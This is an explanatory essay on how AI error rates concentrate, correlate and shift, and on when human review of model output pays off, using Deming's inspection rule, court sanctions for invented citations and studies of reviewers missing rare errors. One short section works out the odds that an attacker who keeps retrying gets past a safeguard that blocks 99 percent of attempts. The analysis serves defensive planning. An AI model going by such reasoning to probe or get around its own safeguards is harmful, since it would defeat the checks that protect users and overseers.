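Differences between languages are common. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found that the same models hallucinated more in Danish, and especially in Icelandic, than in English or German. Zolkepli compared Whisper large-v3 with an older Whisper model that the developer Mesolitica had trained further on Malay. Both got 3.5 percent of words wrong on a standard English test. But large-v3 had a character error rate below 15 percent in 35 of 58 languages, while the Malay version did so in only two.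 In a typical language, the Malay version made more errors than there were characters to transcribe, which is possible because invented characters count as errors.

Errors can also fall mainly on one group of people. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial transcription services on recordings of people with and without aphasia. All six had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. Even the best service, Rev AI, got 12 percent of words wrong for these speakers and 6 percent for the others. The gap remained when the team matched the recordings for age, education, background noise and several other factors. The transcripts date from October 2023, so today's services may do better.

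In the same study, error rates were 4 to 9 points higher when Mei and colleagues gave every recording equal weight than when they gave every word equal weight. Someone who says little has almost no influence on a word-weighted average, however bad the transcript.

Concentrated errors are easier to reduce if the operator knows where they fall. In the example above, sending the 50,000 documents in other languages to human staff would halve the error rate on the rest, while adding only 5 percent of the documents to the staff's workload. This would not work if the errors were scattered at random across all million documents.

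### The same mistake in every copy

Errors can also cluster because one model handles every case. Suppose a tax office introduces a new rule, and each clerk has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding it and getting every case wrong. If 100 clerks handle 10,000 cases each, on average one clerk will misunderstand the rule and make 10,000 errors in a million cases. The chance that five or more clerks misunderstand it is only about 1 in 300.

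Suppose that copies of a single model handle all million cases, and the model also has a 1 percent chance of misreading the rule. The expected number of errors is still 10,000, but the office has a 99 percent chance of no errors and a 1 percent chance of a million. If the model does misread the rule, no colleague will get different results that might reveal the problem. Real clerks share manuals and training, so they are less independent than this example assumes. Once someone notices the model's mistake, a single correction can fix every copy.

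*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that extra copies of the same model add little. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have the same correlation ρ, N forecasters are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent ones. The measured correlation between copies of the same model was 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies got 67.6 percent of questions right, which was no better than the 70.2 percent that one copy got alone.

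Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong.

Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if each had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend. Faulty answer keys may explain part of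 this trend. When the key is wrong, accurate models would agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. The fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its recorded errors that come from such questions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on hiring, with employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. If each employer used a language model chosen at random, about 20 percent would get none. If all of them used the same model, the figure would be 75 percent. Some of these applicants are presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection is an error. But an applicant whom the shared model misjudges has nowhere else to apply. (Shared errors also limit how well one model can check another, which a later section covers.)

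### Rare targets

High accuracy can be misleading when a system searches for something rare. Suppose a filter screens a million messages, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and is right 99 percent of the time on both fraudulent and legitimate messages. It catches 990 of the fraudulent messages and misses 10. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 legitimate messages, or 9,990. So only about 9 percent of its 10,980 flags are correct.

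The filter makes 10,000 errors in all, so its accuracy is 99 percent. A program that never flagged anything would make only 1,000 errors and have an accuracy of 99.9 percent, although it would be useless.

The share of flags that are correct is d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)), where b is the share of items that are bad, d is the catch rate and f is the share of good items that the filter flags by mistake. The table applies this formula to the same filter with different numbers of bad items.

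| Bad items per million | Flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 108,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 19,800 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,980 | 9% |
| 100 | 10,098 | 1% |

If a tester used equal numbers of good and bad items, 99 percent of the filter's flags would be correct. When only 1,000 items in a million are bad, the filter could flag no more than about 110 good items by mistake for even nine in ten flags to be correct. That requires almost 99.99 percent reliability on good items.

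Whether a 9 percent hit rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged messages. If staff read each one, they can find 990 of the 1,000 frauds by reading only about 1 percent of all messages. If the filter blocks flagged messages automatically, it stops ten legitimate messages for every fraudulent one.

### Changing inputs

An error rate depends on the inputs, so it can change even when the system stays the same. In the document example, if the share of documents in other languages rises from 5 to 20 percent, the overall error rate rises from 1 to 2.5 percent, even though the rate for each group stays the same. Likewise, if fraud falls from 1 in 100 messages to 1 in 1,000, the share of flags that are correct drops from 50 to 9 percent with the same filter.

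*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence is no longer valid when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. For example, an AI maintenance assistant may retrieve a procedure that the manufacturer has replaced. The language model presents it as current and the technician follows it, yet no single component seems to have failed.

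The failure rate also depends on how the inputs are prepared. Whisper failed on 54.7 percent of noisy YouTube clips, but Zolkepli found the same signs of failure in only 0.41 percent of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos that its makers had cut to include only speech. Switching software may also lead to more invented text from the same model. Whisper's original program has settings that help suppress text during silence, but vLLM, a popular program for running models at high volume, doesn't offer them.

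A new version of a model can reduce one kind of error and increase another. A second Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, produced text for 9.3 percent of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9 percent for large-v3. But when people actually spoke the stock phrases that Whisper tends to invent, it transcribed only 41.1 percent of them, compared with 69.8 percent for large-v3. Someone who tested the update only on silence and noise would see a large improvement and miss the increase in omitted speech.

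The published hallucination rate for a medical summarization system may be far from the rate a new user gets. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, notes that published rates range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. It also cites a review of 30 studies in which only two tested a system on data from outside the institutions or patient groups used to develop it. A hospital therefore has little basis for adopting another hospital's figure.

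### Deliberate attempts to cause a failure

Ordinary users run into errors by accident, but some people look for them, such as by trying to make a system approve something it should refuse. If a safeguard blocks 99 percent of these attempts and each attempt is independent, the earlier formula for at least one error gives a 10 percent chance of getting past it within 10 attempts, 63 percent within 100 and 95 percent within 300.

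This is pass@k from the attacker's point of view, since one success is enough. Each additional nine of reliability multiplies the attempts needed by ten, so at 99.99 percent reliability, an attacker needs about 10,000 attempts for a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Whether that is enough protection depends on what attempts cost, how fast they are, and whether anyone notices them. Limiting attempts can therefore be as valuable as improving the model.

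Real attempts are rarely independent. If a system reliably refuses a particular request, repeating it won't help, but someone who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Someone who finds a weakness can also share the successful attempt with others. And an error rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to requests chosen to cause a failure, for which the rate may be much higher.

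### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure several of these differences directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The team used 165 research tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and other tools. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used only the 26 airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of mistakes. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team divided reliability into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

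| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Repeated runs of the same task, including the steps taken and the cost |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with reworded instructions, faulty tools or new data formats, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | The agent's own rating of each attempt, set against the result |
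| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model's assessment of each run |

A task's score for consistency of results is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, since they are equally consistent. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7 percent of the time but scores 0.80 on this measure, close to the 0.83 of the top-ranked agent for overall reliability.

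Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when the team merely reworded the instructions. Agents got better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

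Whether reliability improves only "slightly" depends partly on the scale. Overall reliability scores run from 0.69 for the least accurate agent to 0.85 for the most accurate, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. That increase cuts the distance to a perfect score by about half. Over the same range, the failure rate falls to about a quarter of its starting value, so reliability does lag behind accuracy, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

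The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left out safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

The team acknowledges several limitations. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Language models, which can make mistakes, judged the safety violations. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Where possible, the team turned off randomness in the models' word choice, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The study does not cover deliberate attacks.

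A more basic objection is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Until agents reach it, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its operator can identify and avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails unpredictably.

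For consistency, the objection becomes strong well before accuracy reaches 100 percent. Under the team's formula, an agent with 80 percent accuracy can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1 for consistency of results, but one with 99 percent accuracy must score at least 0.96. Kelly and colleagues' results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than any in this study, also suggest that consistency on short questions is now high. But accuracy doesn't limit how severe each failure is. Two agents can both succeed 99 percent of the time even if one misfiles documents when it fails and the other deletes them.

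In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether people could tolerate a completely unpredictable 1 percent error rate. They think not, at least for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences. They say such agents would need three to five nines of accuracy (99.9 to 99.999 percent) before reliability stopped being a separate concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each further nine to be about as hard to reach as the last.

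## When review can be dropped: the break-even error rate

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of three to five nines (99.9 to 99.999 percent reliability) applies to agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences. Many jobs need far less reliability. How much a job needs depends on what the model saves, what review costs, how many errors reviewers catch and how much an uncaught error costs.

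### Three ways of working

An organisation can use a model's output unchecked, have someone review every output, or do the work by hand. This section compares the value of each option per item, with working by hand set at zero. The saving from using the model instead of a person, before any review, is v, which includes the avoided cost of human errors. The cost of reviewing one item is r. As before, p is the error rate, d the catch rate and L the average loss from an escaped error.

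Suppose a clerk's time costs $4 an item, the clerk gets one item in 500 wrong, and each mistake costs $500. Mistakes add an average of $1 an item, so an item done by hand costs $5 on average. If the model and the software around it cost $2 an item, v is $3.

| Way of working | Value per item |
|---|---|
| Unchecked use | v − pL |
| Reviewed use | v − r − p(1 − d)L |
| By hand | 0 |

Unchecked use keeps the whole saving but incurs the loss from every error. Review costs r per item and prevents an average loss of pdL, so it is better than no review when p is above r/(dL), the first break-even rate. Unchecked use is better than working by hand when p is below v/L.

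An organisation should run a model unchecked only if its error rate, p, is below both r/(dL) and v/L. If p is below r/(dL) but above v/L, neither review nor the model is worth its cost.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves almost the same rule for software that reads amounts and account numbers from invoices and bank statements. In the symbols used here, review is worthwhile when p exceeds r/L plus the error rate that remains after review. If reviewers catch a fixed share d of errors, the remaining rate is p(1 − d), and the condition becomes p > r/(dL).

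For a given catch rate d, the break-even error rate r/(dL) depends only on the ratio of the loss from an error, L, to the cost of a review, r. If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, a 99 percent reliable model needs review when the loss from one error exceeds the cost of 125 reviews. At 99.9 percent reliability, the threshold rises to the cost of 1,250 reviews.

*DATUM* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning by language models, compares automated methods with full review by their expected loss per item. The unit of loss is one review, so reviewing everything has a loss of 1 per item. As the loss from a missed error increases from 1 review to 200, the expected loss of the automated methods rises. It rises most slowly for the method the study proposes, so that method's loss stays lower than that of full review at higher stakes than its rivals' losses do.

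### A 99 percent reliable model that loses money

The clerk's example assumes that review catches 80 percent of errors and costs $3.50 an item. That is nearly as much as the clerk's own time, because the reviewer has to open the same documents and work out the right answer before judging the model's. The table also shows what would happen if review cost only $1 an item.

| Error rate | Unchecked | Reviewed at $3.50 | Reviewed at $1 |
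|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$7.00 | −$2.50 | $0.00 |
| 1% | −$2.00 | −$1.50 | +$1.00 |
| 0.6% | $0.00 | −$1.10 | +$1.40 |
| 0.1% | +$2.50 | −$0.60 | +$1.90 |
| 0.01% | +$2.95 | −$0.51 | +$1.99 |

The model saves $3 an item, but at a 1 percent error rate, errors that cost $500 each add an average of $5 an item. Using the output unchecked therefore loses $2 an item. Review costs $3.50 an item and cuts the loss from errors to $1, which leaves a total loss of $1.50. Review is better than no review because the error rate is above the break-even rate of 0.875 percent, but working by hand is better than both because the organisation loses money on the model either way.

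At an error rate of 0.1 percent, unchecked use gains $2.50 an item. It breaks even at v/L, which is 0.6 percent, so the model becomes worth using above 99.4 percent reliability. Below that level, more careful reviewers would not help, because reviewing at $3.50 an item would lose 50 cents an item even if the model never made a mistake.

If review cost only $1 an item, reviewed use would be the best choice for any error rate between 0.25 and 2 percent, and the same 99 percent reliable model would gain $1 an item. In general, reviewed use can be the best of the three options only if r is less than dv, which is $2.40 in the example. This is because when p = v/L, unchecked use is worth nothing and reviewed use is worth dv − r.

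Lowering the model's price raises v but does not change r/(dL), so a lower price alone is no reason to stop reviewing. If the model cost nothing to run, v would be $5. At a 1 percent error rate, unchecked use would then break even, while reviewed use would gain 50 cents.

When a reviewer finds an error, someone also has to redo the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this cost in its model of how workers use AI. If redoing an item costs c, each error caught saves only L − c, and the first break-even rate becomes r/(d(L − c)). With c at $4, the rate rises only from 0.875 to 0.882 percent. The correction matters more when an escaped error costs little more than an early fix, as with a spelling mistake that anyone can fix later.

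Reviewers can also change a right answer to a wrong one, and Lonkar recommends measuring how often they do. If they spoil one correct output in 1,000, the break-even rate in the example rises to just under 1 percent. With a model that errs only once in 1,000 items, such reviewers would remove 0.8 errors per 1,000 items and add about one, so review would make the output worse even if it were free. (The next section covers how many errors reviewers actually catch.)

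### When volume matters again

All these values are per item, so the break-even error rate doesn't depend on volume. At a 1 percent error rate, unchecked use loses $2,000 on a thousand items and $2 million on a million, and working by hand is better in both cases. If each error cost $100 instead of $500, a million items would still contain 10,000 errors, but unchecked use would save money overall.

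Volume matters again if there is a limit on total harm. Suppose a company can afford to lose at most $250,000 a year to errors, which is 500 errors at $500 each. It can then accept an error rate of 0.5 percent on 100,000 items a year, but only 0.05 percent on a million. A limit can also apply to one kind of error. Lonkar proposes that the organisation set a maximum rate for each critical kind, such as wrong amounts or missing minus signs, so that savings elsewhere can't justify exceeding it.

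There may also be too few reviewers. A reviewer who takes five minutes per item can check about 21,000 items in a working year, so checking a million items in a year would take about 47 reviewers. An organisation with ten can check about a fifth of the items, even if all of them are worth reviewing according to the formula. For the rest, it has to choose between using the output unchecked and doing the work by hand.

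The loss per error may grow with the number of errors. A company can apologize for one wrong letter to a customer, but a thousand wrong letters may lead to an investigation. Suppose a company with a 0.1 percent error rate will face a $3 million investigation if it makes more than 500 errors in a year. At 400,000 items, it expects 400 errors and gains $1 million. At a million items, it expects 1,000 errors, and the investigation turns a $2.5 million gain into a $500,000 loss. Clustered errors make the limit easier to exceed, because one bad week can add hundreds of errors to the year's total.

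Fixed costs, by contrast, are easier to recover at high volume. If building and testing the system costs $1 million, a gain of $2.50 an item pays for it only after 400,000 items. A large user can therefore justify spending money to lower the error rate when a small user could never recover it.

### Deming's inspection rule

Manufacturers face the same decision when they choose whether to inspect the parts they buy. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming considered it in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out his all-or-none rule. If k1 is the cost of inspecting one part and k2 is the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad part, the break-even share of bad parts is k1/k2. It is cheapest to inspect nothing below that share and everything above it. The ratio k1/k2 is r/(dL) with a catch rate of 100 percent.

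The rule never calls for checking only half the parts, because they all look alike before inspection. If inspecting one part is worth more than it costs, so is inspecting the next, and inspecting a random half would produce only half the gain. This argument fails if a system can tell which items are doubtful, a case discussed in a later section.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and a repair $30, so the break-even rate was 1 percent. Only 0.015 percent of the circuits were bad, and with 60 circuits in each set, the needless testing cost $17.76 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate of 0.05 percent, so checking every transaction cost the store least.

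The store's transactions were as reliable as the 99.9 percent model in the clerk's example, and an error cost the same $500. But a check costs 14 times as much in the clerk's example, so the store should check every transaction and the model's user should check none of the output. A reliability requirement therefore means little unless the cost of a check is also known.

Deming's rule has four assumptions:

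- The decision concerns a single part.
- The manufacturer tests the finished product before it leaves.
- A bad part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part always lets it pass.
- The manufacturer has spare parts to replace the bad ones.

The final test matters most for language models, because their output often goes into use without one. In manufacturing, the test keeps every bad part from reaching a customer, so skipping inspection only means finding faults later, when they cost more to fix. An invented dose in a medical record can remain there until it harms someone, so L has to cover that harm as well as the repair.

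The rule also requires a stable process. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes statistical control as a state in which only random variation remains, and says that factories reach it by removing particular causes of trouble one at a time. SPC for Excel points out that even a manufacturer that inspects nothing under the rule should test enough parts to know that the process is in control.

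A language model can easily fail this condition, because its inputs change and its supplier updates it. Suppose a model in the clerk's example errs on 0.1 percent of items for 51 weeks and on 5 percent in the week after an update. Its average error rate for the year is about 0.19 percent, well below both break-even rates. But during the bad week, unchecked use loses $22 an item, and the organisation would do better to return to manual work until the fault is fixed.

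The quality engineer Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Inspection was meant to stop once the processes improved, but in several cases they never improved enough, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A company that counts on dropping review once the model improves should therefore check whether it could afford to keep reviewing.

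L is the hardest quantity to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of Deming's rule but notes that most of the cost of a bad part is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. He adds that a fault does more damage the later someone finds it. Deming wrote that "no dollar-value" fits a customer's unhappiness. He suspected that Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical quality control in 1949 if they had relied on a cost-benefit analysis.

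An organisation that can't name an exact loss per error can solve the formulas for L instead. In the clerk's example, a higher L also raises v, because the clerk's errors become more expensive. With an error rate of 1 percent, unchecked use beats manual work only if an average error costs less than $250. At 0.1 percent, the model errs less often than the clerk, so unchecked use beats manual work whatever an error costs, and it beats review at $3.50 as long as an error costs less than $4,375. A manager who can't say whether an error costs $500 or $900 may still be confident that it costs between $250 and $4,375, which is enough to rule out unchecked use of the 99 percent model and to run the 99.9 percent model without review.

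### Product tags and court filings

An online shop might use a model to tag a million products by colour, material and style. The figures in this example are illustrative. A wrong tag costs 50 cents on average, because a few shoppers miss the product and someone may later correct the tag. Tagging by hand would cost 20 cents more than using the model. Checking a tag costs 10 cents and catches 80 percent of errors.

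The first break-even rate is 25 percent, so the shop should not check the tags unless more than a quarter of them are wrong. At 99 percent reliability, 10,000 wrong tags cost it $5,000. Checking all the tags would cost $100,000 and prevent $4,000 of that loss. This job needs far less than 99 percent reliability, except for tags such as "contains no nuts", where an error can injure someone. Those tags need a separate calculation with their own value of L.

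The consequences of an error are very different for a lawyer who files a model's work with a court. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names and quotations, and judges penalise lawyers who cite them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge questioned them, they submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023.

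Details of that case come from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions worldwide about such material. The database had 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Between May and October, it grew by about five cases a day.

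Vaquill counted 587 US cases involving lawyers, 361 of them from 2026. Only 158 record a sum of money above $1, and 116 record a professional sanction. The sums, which include legal fees as well as fines, have a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. More than half of the US cases involve people who represented themselves.

Recent penalties vary just as much. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers. A New York judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In early 2026, the Sixth Circuit issued a $30,000 fine, which ComplexDiscovery (2026) describes as the highest reported from a federal appeals court for invented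 citations.

Suppose that looking up a citation costs $10 and catches 95 percent of invented ones. If each invented citation that goes undetected costs $3,000, checking saves money at any error rate above 0.35 percent, or one citation in 285. If each costs $39,000, checking saves money at any error rate above about one in 3,700. A model that invents 1 percent of its citations needs checking in both cases. If its errors were independent, about 18 percent of its filings with 20 citations would contain at least one invented citation.

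However, the database counts only fabrications that a court noticed and discussed, and nobody knows how many others went unchallenged. If only one in ten fabrications led to a $3,000 penalty, the average penalty would be $300 and the break-even rate would rise to 3.5 percent. Fines alone would then not justify checking a model that invents 1 percent of its citations. Harm to the client is a better reason to check. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT. If a fabrication adds even a 1 percent chance of losing a $200,000 claim, it adds $2,000 to L and brings the break-even rate back below 0.5 percent.

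Specialised tools have not removed the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer systems may do better, and those rates are not specific to invented cases. But at an error rate of 17 percent, a $10 check pays for itself if an error costs more than about $62.

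Errors in an early draft can also show a lawyer that the error rate for that document is high and that it needs review, whatever the model's average rate. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. It contained seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and the judge fined the lawyer $1,000.

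### The comparison with human error

The main objection to demanding more than 99 percent reliability is that people make mistakes too. A model that errs once in 100 items should be compared with the process it would replace, even if its error rate looks bad in isolation.

Deming gives figures for one such process, at a freight company terminal where 150 drivers made 617 recorded mistakes in a year, such as signing for ten cartons and collecting nine. Each driver made 1,000 or more trips, so they made mistakes on at most about 0.4 percent of trips and were about 99.6 percent reliable, not counting unrecorded mistakes. Each mistake cost around $50, which averages about 20 cents per trip, and the company could operate at that rate.

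The cost model already accounts for this objection, because v includes the cost of human errors. If h is the human error rate and s is the saving apart from errors, the break-even rate v/L equals h + s/L. In the clerk's example, h is 0.2 percent and s is $2, so the model may err on 0.6 percent of items, three times as often as the clerk. If an error cost $50, the model could err on 4.2 percent. At $50,000, the limit would be 0.204 percent, almost the same as the clerk's rate. The objection is correct that a model does not have to be perfect, but when errors are very expensive, savings on labour hardly matter and the model has to be about as reliable as a person.

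*AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a forum post, rejects the comparison with people altogether. It argues that societies will depend on AI more than on any earlier technology, so AI must be more reliable than all of them. The post is concerned with catastrophes, for which no saving could compensate, and there a strict limit on total harm makes more sense than an average. Such a limit is a poor rule for product tags, and one reply to the post makes the similar point that search engines are extremely unreliable but people still find them useful.

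The formula assumes that the model's errors cost as much as a person's, but they can cost more. A tired lawyer may give the wrong page number for a real decision but rarely invents a decision, as a language model can. If each of the model's errors costs $1,000 and each of the clerk's still costs $500, the permitted error rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 percent.

The model's errors may also be harder to notice than a person's. Organisations have had years to build checks for the mistakes people usually make. In Deming's freight company, someone further along the chain counted the cartons and found one missing. A fluent but invented sentence may pass through every later stage because nobody there has a reason to question it.

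Suppose an error costs $20 if someone notices it in time and $980 otherwise. If colleagues notice half of the clerk's errors, each error costs $500 on average. If they notice only a tenth of the model's errors, the average is $884, and the model's permitted error rate falls to 0.34 percent. The model's errors can also cost less than the clerk's, for instance if they are formatting errors that a simple program rejects.

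### Reversibility

An error does less harm if someone can undo it. A shop can change a wrong tag in seconds, but a patient can't undo taking the wrong drug. Pan and colleagues treat recovery from failures as part of an AI system's reliability, along with detecting failures and limiting their severity.

Making errors reversible can substitute for making them rarer. Suppose the organisation in the clerk's example holds every result for a few days before it takes effect, which lets people correct 90 percent of errors at $20 each. The average loss per error falls from $500 to $116. The delay makes the clerk's errors cheaper too, so v falls to about $2.23, but the permitted error rate still rises to 1.9 percent. The 99 percent reliable model that lost $2 an item now gains about $1.07, without review or any improvement to the model. The calculation ignores the cost of the delay, which may be large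 if customers are waiting.

In court, too, the damage depends partly on how quickly a lawyer corrects the error. Vaquill quotes a decision in which the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said a more forthcoming response would probably have led to a lighter penalty. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark when it fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Even when a lawyer admits the mistake, the judge and the other side have already spent time looking for decisions that never existed.

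### Liability

So far, L has meant the whole loss, whoever bears it. A company deciding whether to review may count only its own share. Suppose it bears $100 of each $500 loss and its customers bear the rest. Compared with working by hand, unchecked use at a 1 percent error rate gains the company $1.20 an item and loses its customers $3.20, so together they are $2 worse off. If the company counts only its own losses, it would accept any error rate up to 2.2 percent.

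*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that such decisions will become more common because automation keeps getting cheaper, while checking still depends on scarce experts and slow feedback. This puts companies under pressure to use unverified output and let hidden risks build up. The expense of checking can justify dropping review, but only if the error rate is also below v/L, where L includes other people's losses.

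Liability law can return some of those losses to the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues mention, a tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. Employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes too, so replacing a clerk with a model may change little for an injured customer. The company may bear more of the loss itself, however, if its insurance or its contract with the model's supplier excludes such errors.

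Accountability, which some people see as an advantage of employees over language models, may reduce errors less than it seems. Deming estimated that about 85 percent of trouble came from the system in which people worked and only 15 percent from causes specific to a worker or machine. One freight company sent its drivers the same letter after every mistake, whether it was their first or their fifteenth that year. Deming thought the letters demoralised most of the drivers by blaming them for faults that only management could correct.

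In the US, however, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool produced them. UNC Law Library also reports a new state court rule that requires those who file to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Where such a rule applies, a lawyer can't drop review however reliable the model becomes. The lawyer can only choose between using the model with review and working by hand, and the model is worth using only if it saves more than the combined cost of review and the errors that reviewers miss.

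## How well people catch rare errors

Review has an error rate of its own, so lawyers who are required to check every citation can still miss an invented one. If a share p of N outputs contain an error and reviewers catch a share d of those errors, they miss N × p × (1 − d). With a million outputs, a 1 percent error rate and a 70 percent catch rate, reviewers miss 3,000 of the 10,000 errors.

Catching the other 7,000 means reading a million outputs. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 8,300 hours, or nearly five people's working time for a year. Reviewers spend about 71 minutes reading for each error they find, almost all of it on outputs with nothing wrong. If the model improved to one error in 1,000 and the catch rate stayed at 70 percent, they would spend about 12 hours per error found. But the catch rate might well fall, because people tend to miss rare things more often than common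 ones.

### Rarity and the miss rate

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial version of airport baggage screening, in which volunteers judged whether each image contained a target. False alarms were negligible, but volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images had one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

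The table applies those miss rates to a million outputs, assuming that errors in text are as easy to find as targets in the images.

| Error rate | Errors | Miss rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 7% | 35,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 16% | 16,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |

Between the last two rows, errors fall tenfold but escaped errors fall only about fivefold. The better model is still safer, because at an error rate of 0.1 percent only 1,000 errors would escape even if reviewers missed them all. But review is worth less when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. In the clerk's example, if the catch rate fell from 80 to 50 percent, the break-even error rate would rise from 0.875 to 1.4 percent, and reviewing the output of the 99 percent reliable model would cost more than it saved.

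*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly argues that checking very accurate output can become more expensive because people miss rare errors. It adds that volume may grow faster than accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50 percent.

Experts also miss more targets when those targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30 percent of cancers when cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening, but only 12 percent of the same cancers when they were common. How rare each particular kind of target is also matters. In a search game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items and spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1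 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer who is good at finding common errors may therefore still miss a rare and serious one.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study how people's judgments change when targets become rare. People seem to be just as able to tell a target from its surroundings, but they need much more evidence before they report one. This increase was larger when the experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

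Most people who review a model's output get no such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate how often they miss rare errors. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. Few experiments used targets rarer than 1 percent. In some classification experiments without feedback, rarity instead led people to count more borderline cases as targets. A reviewer who did this would waste time correcting harmless wording.

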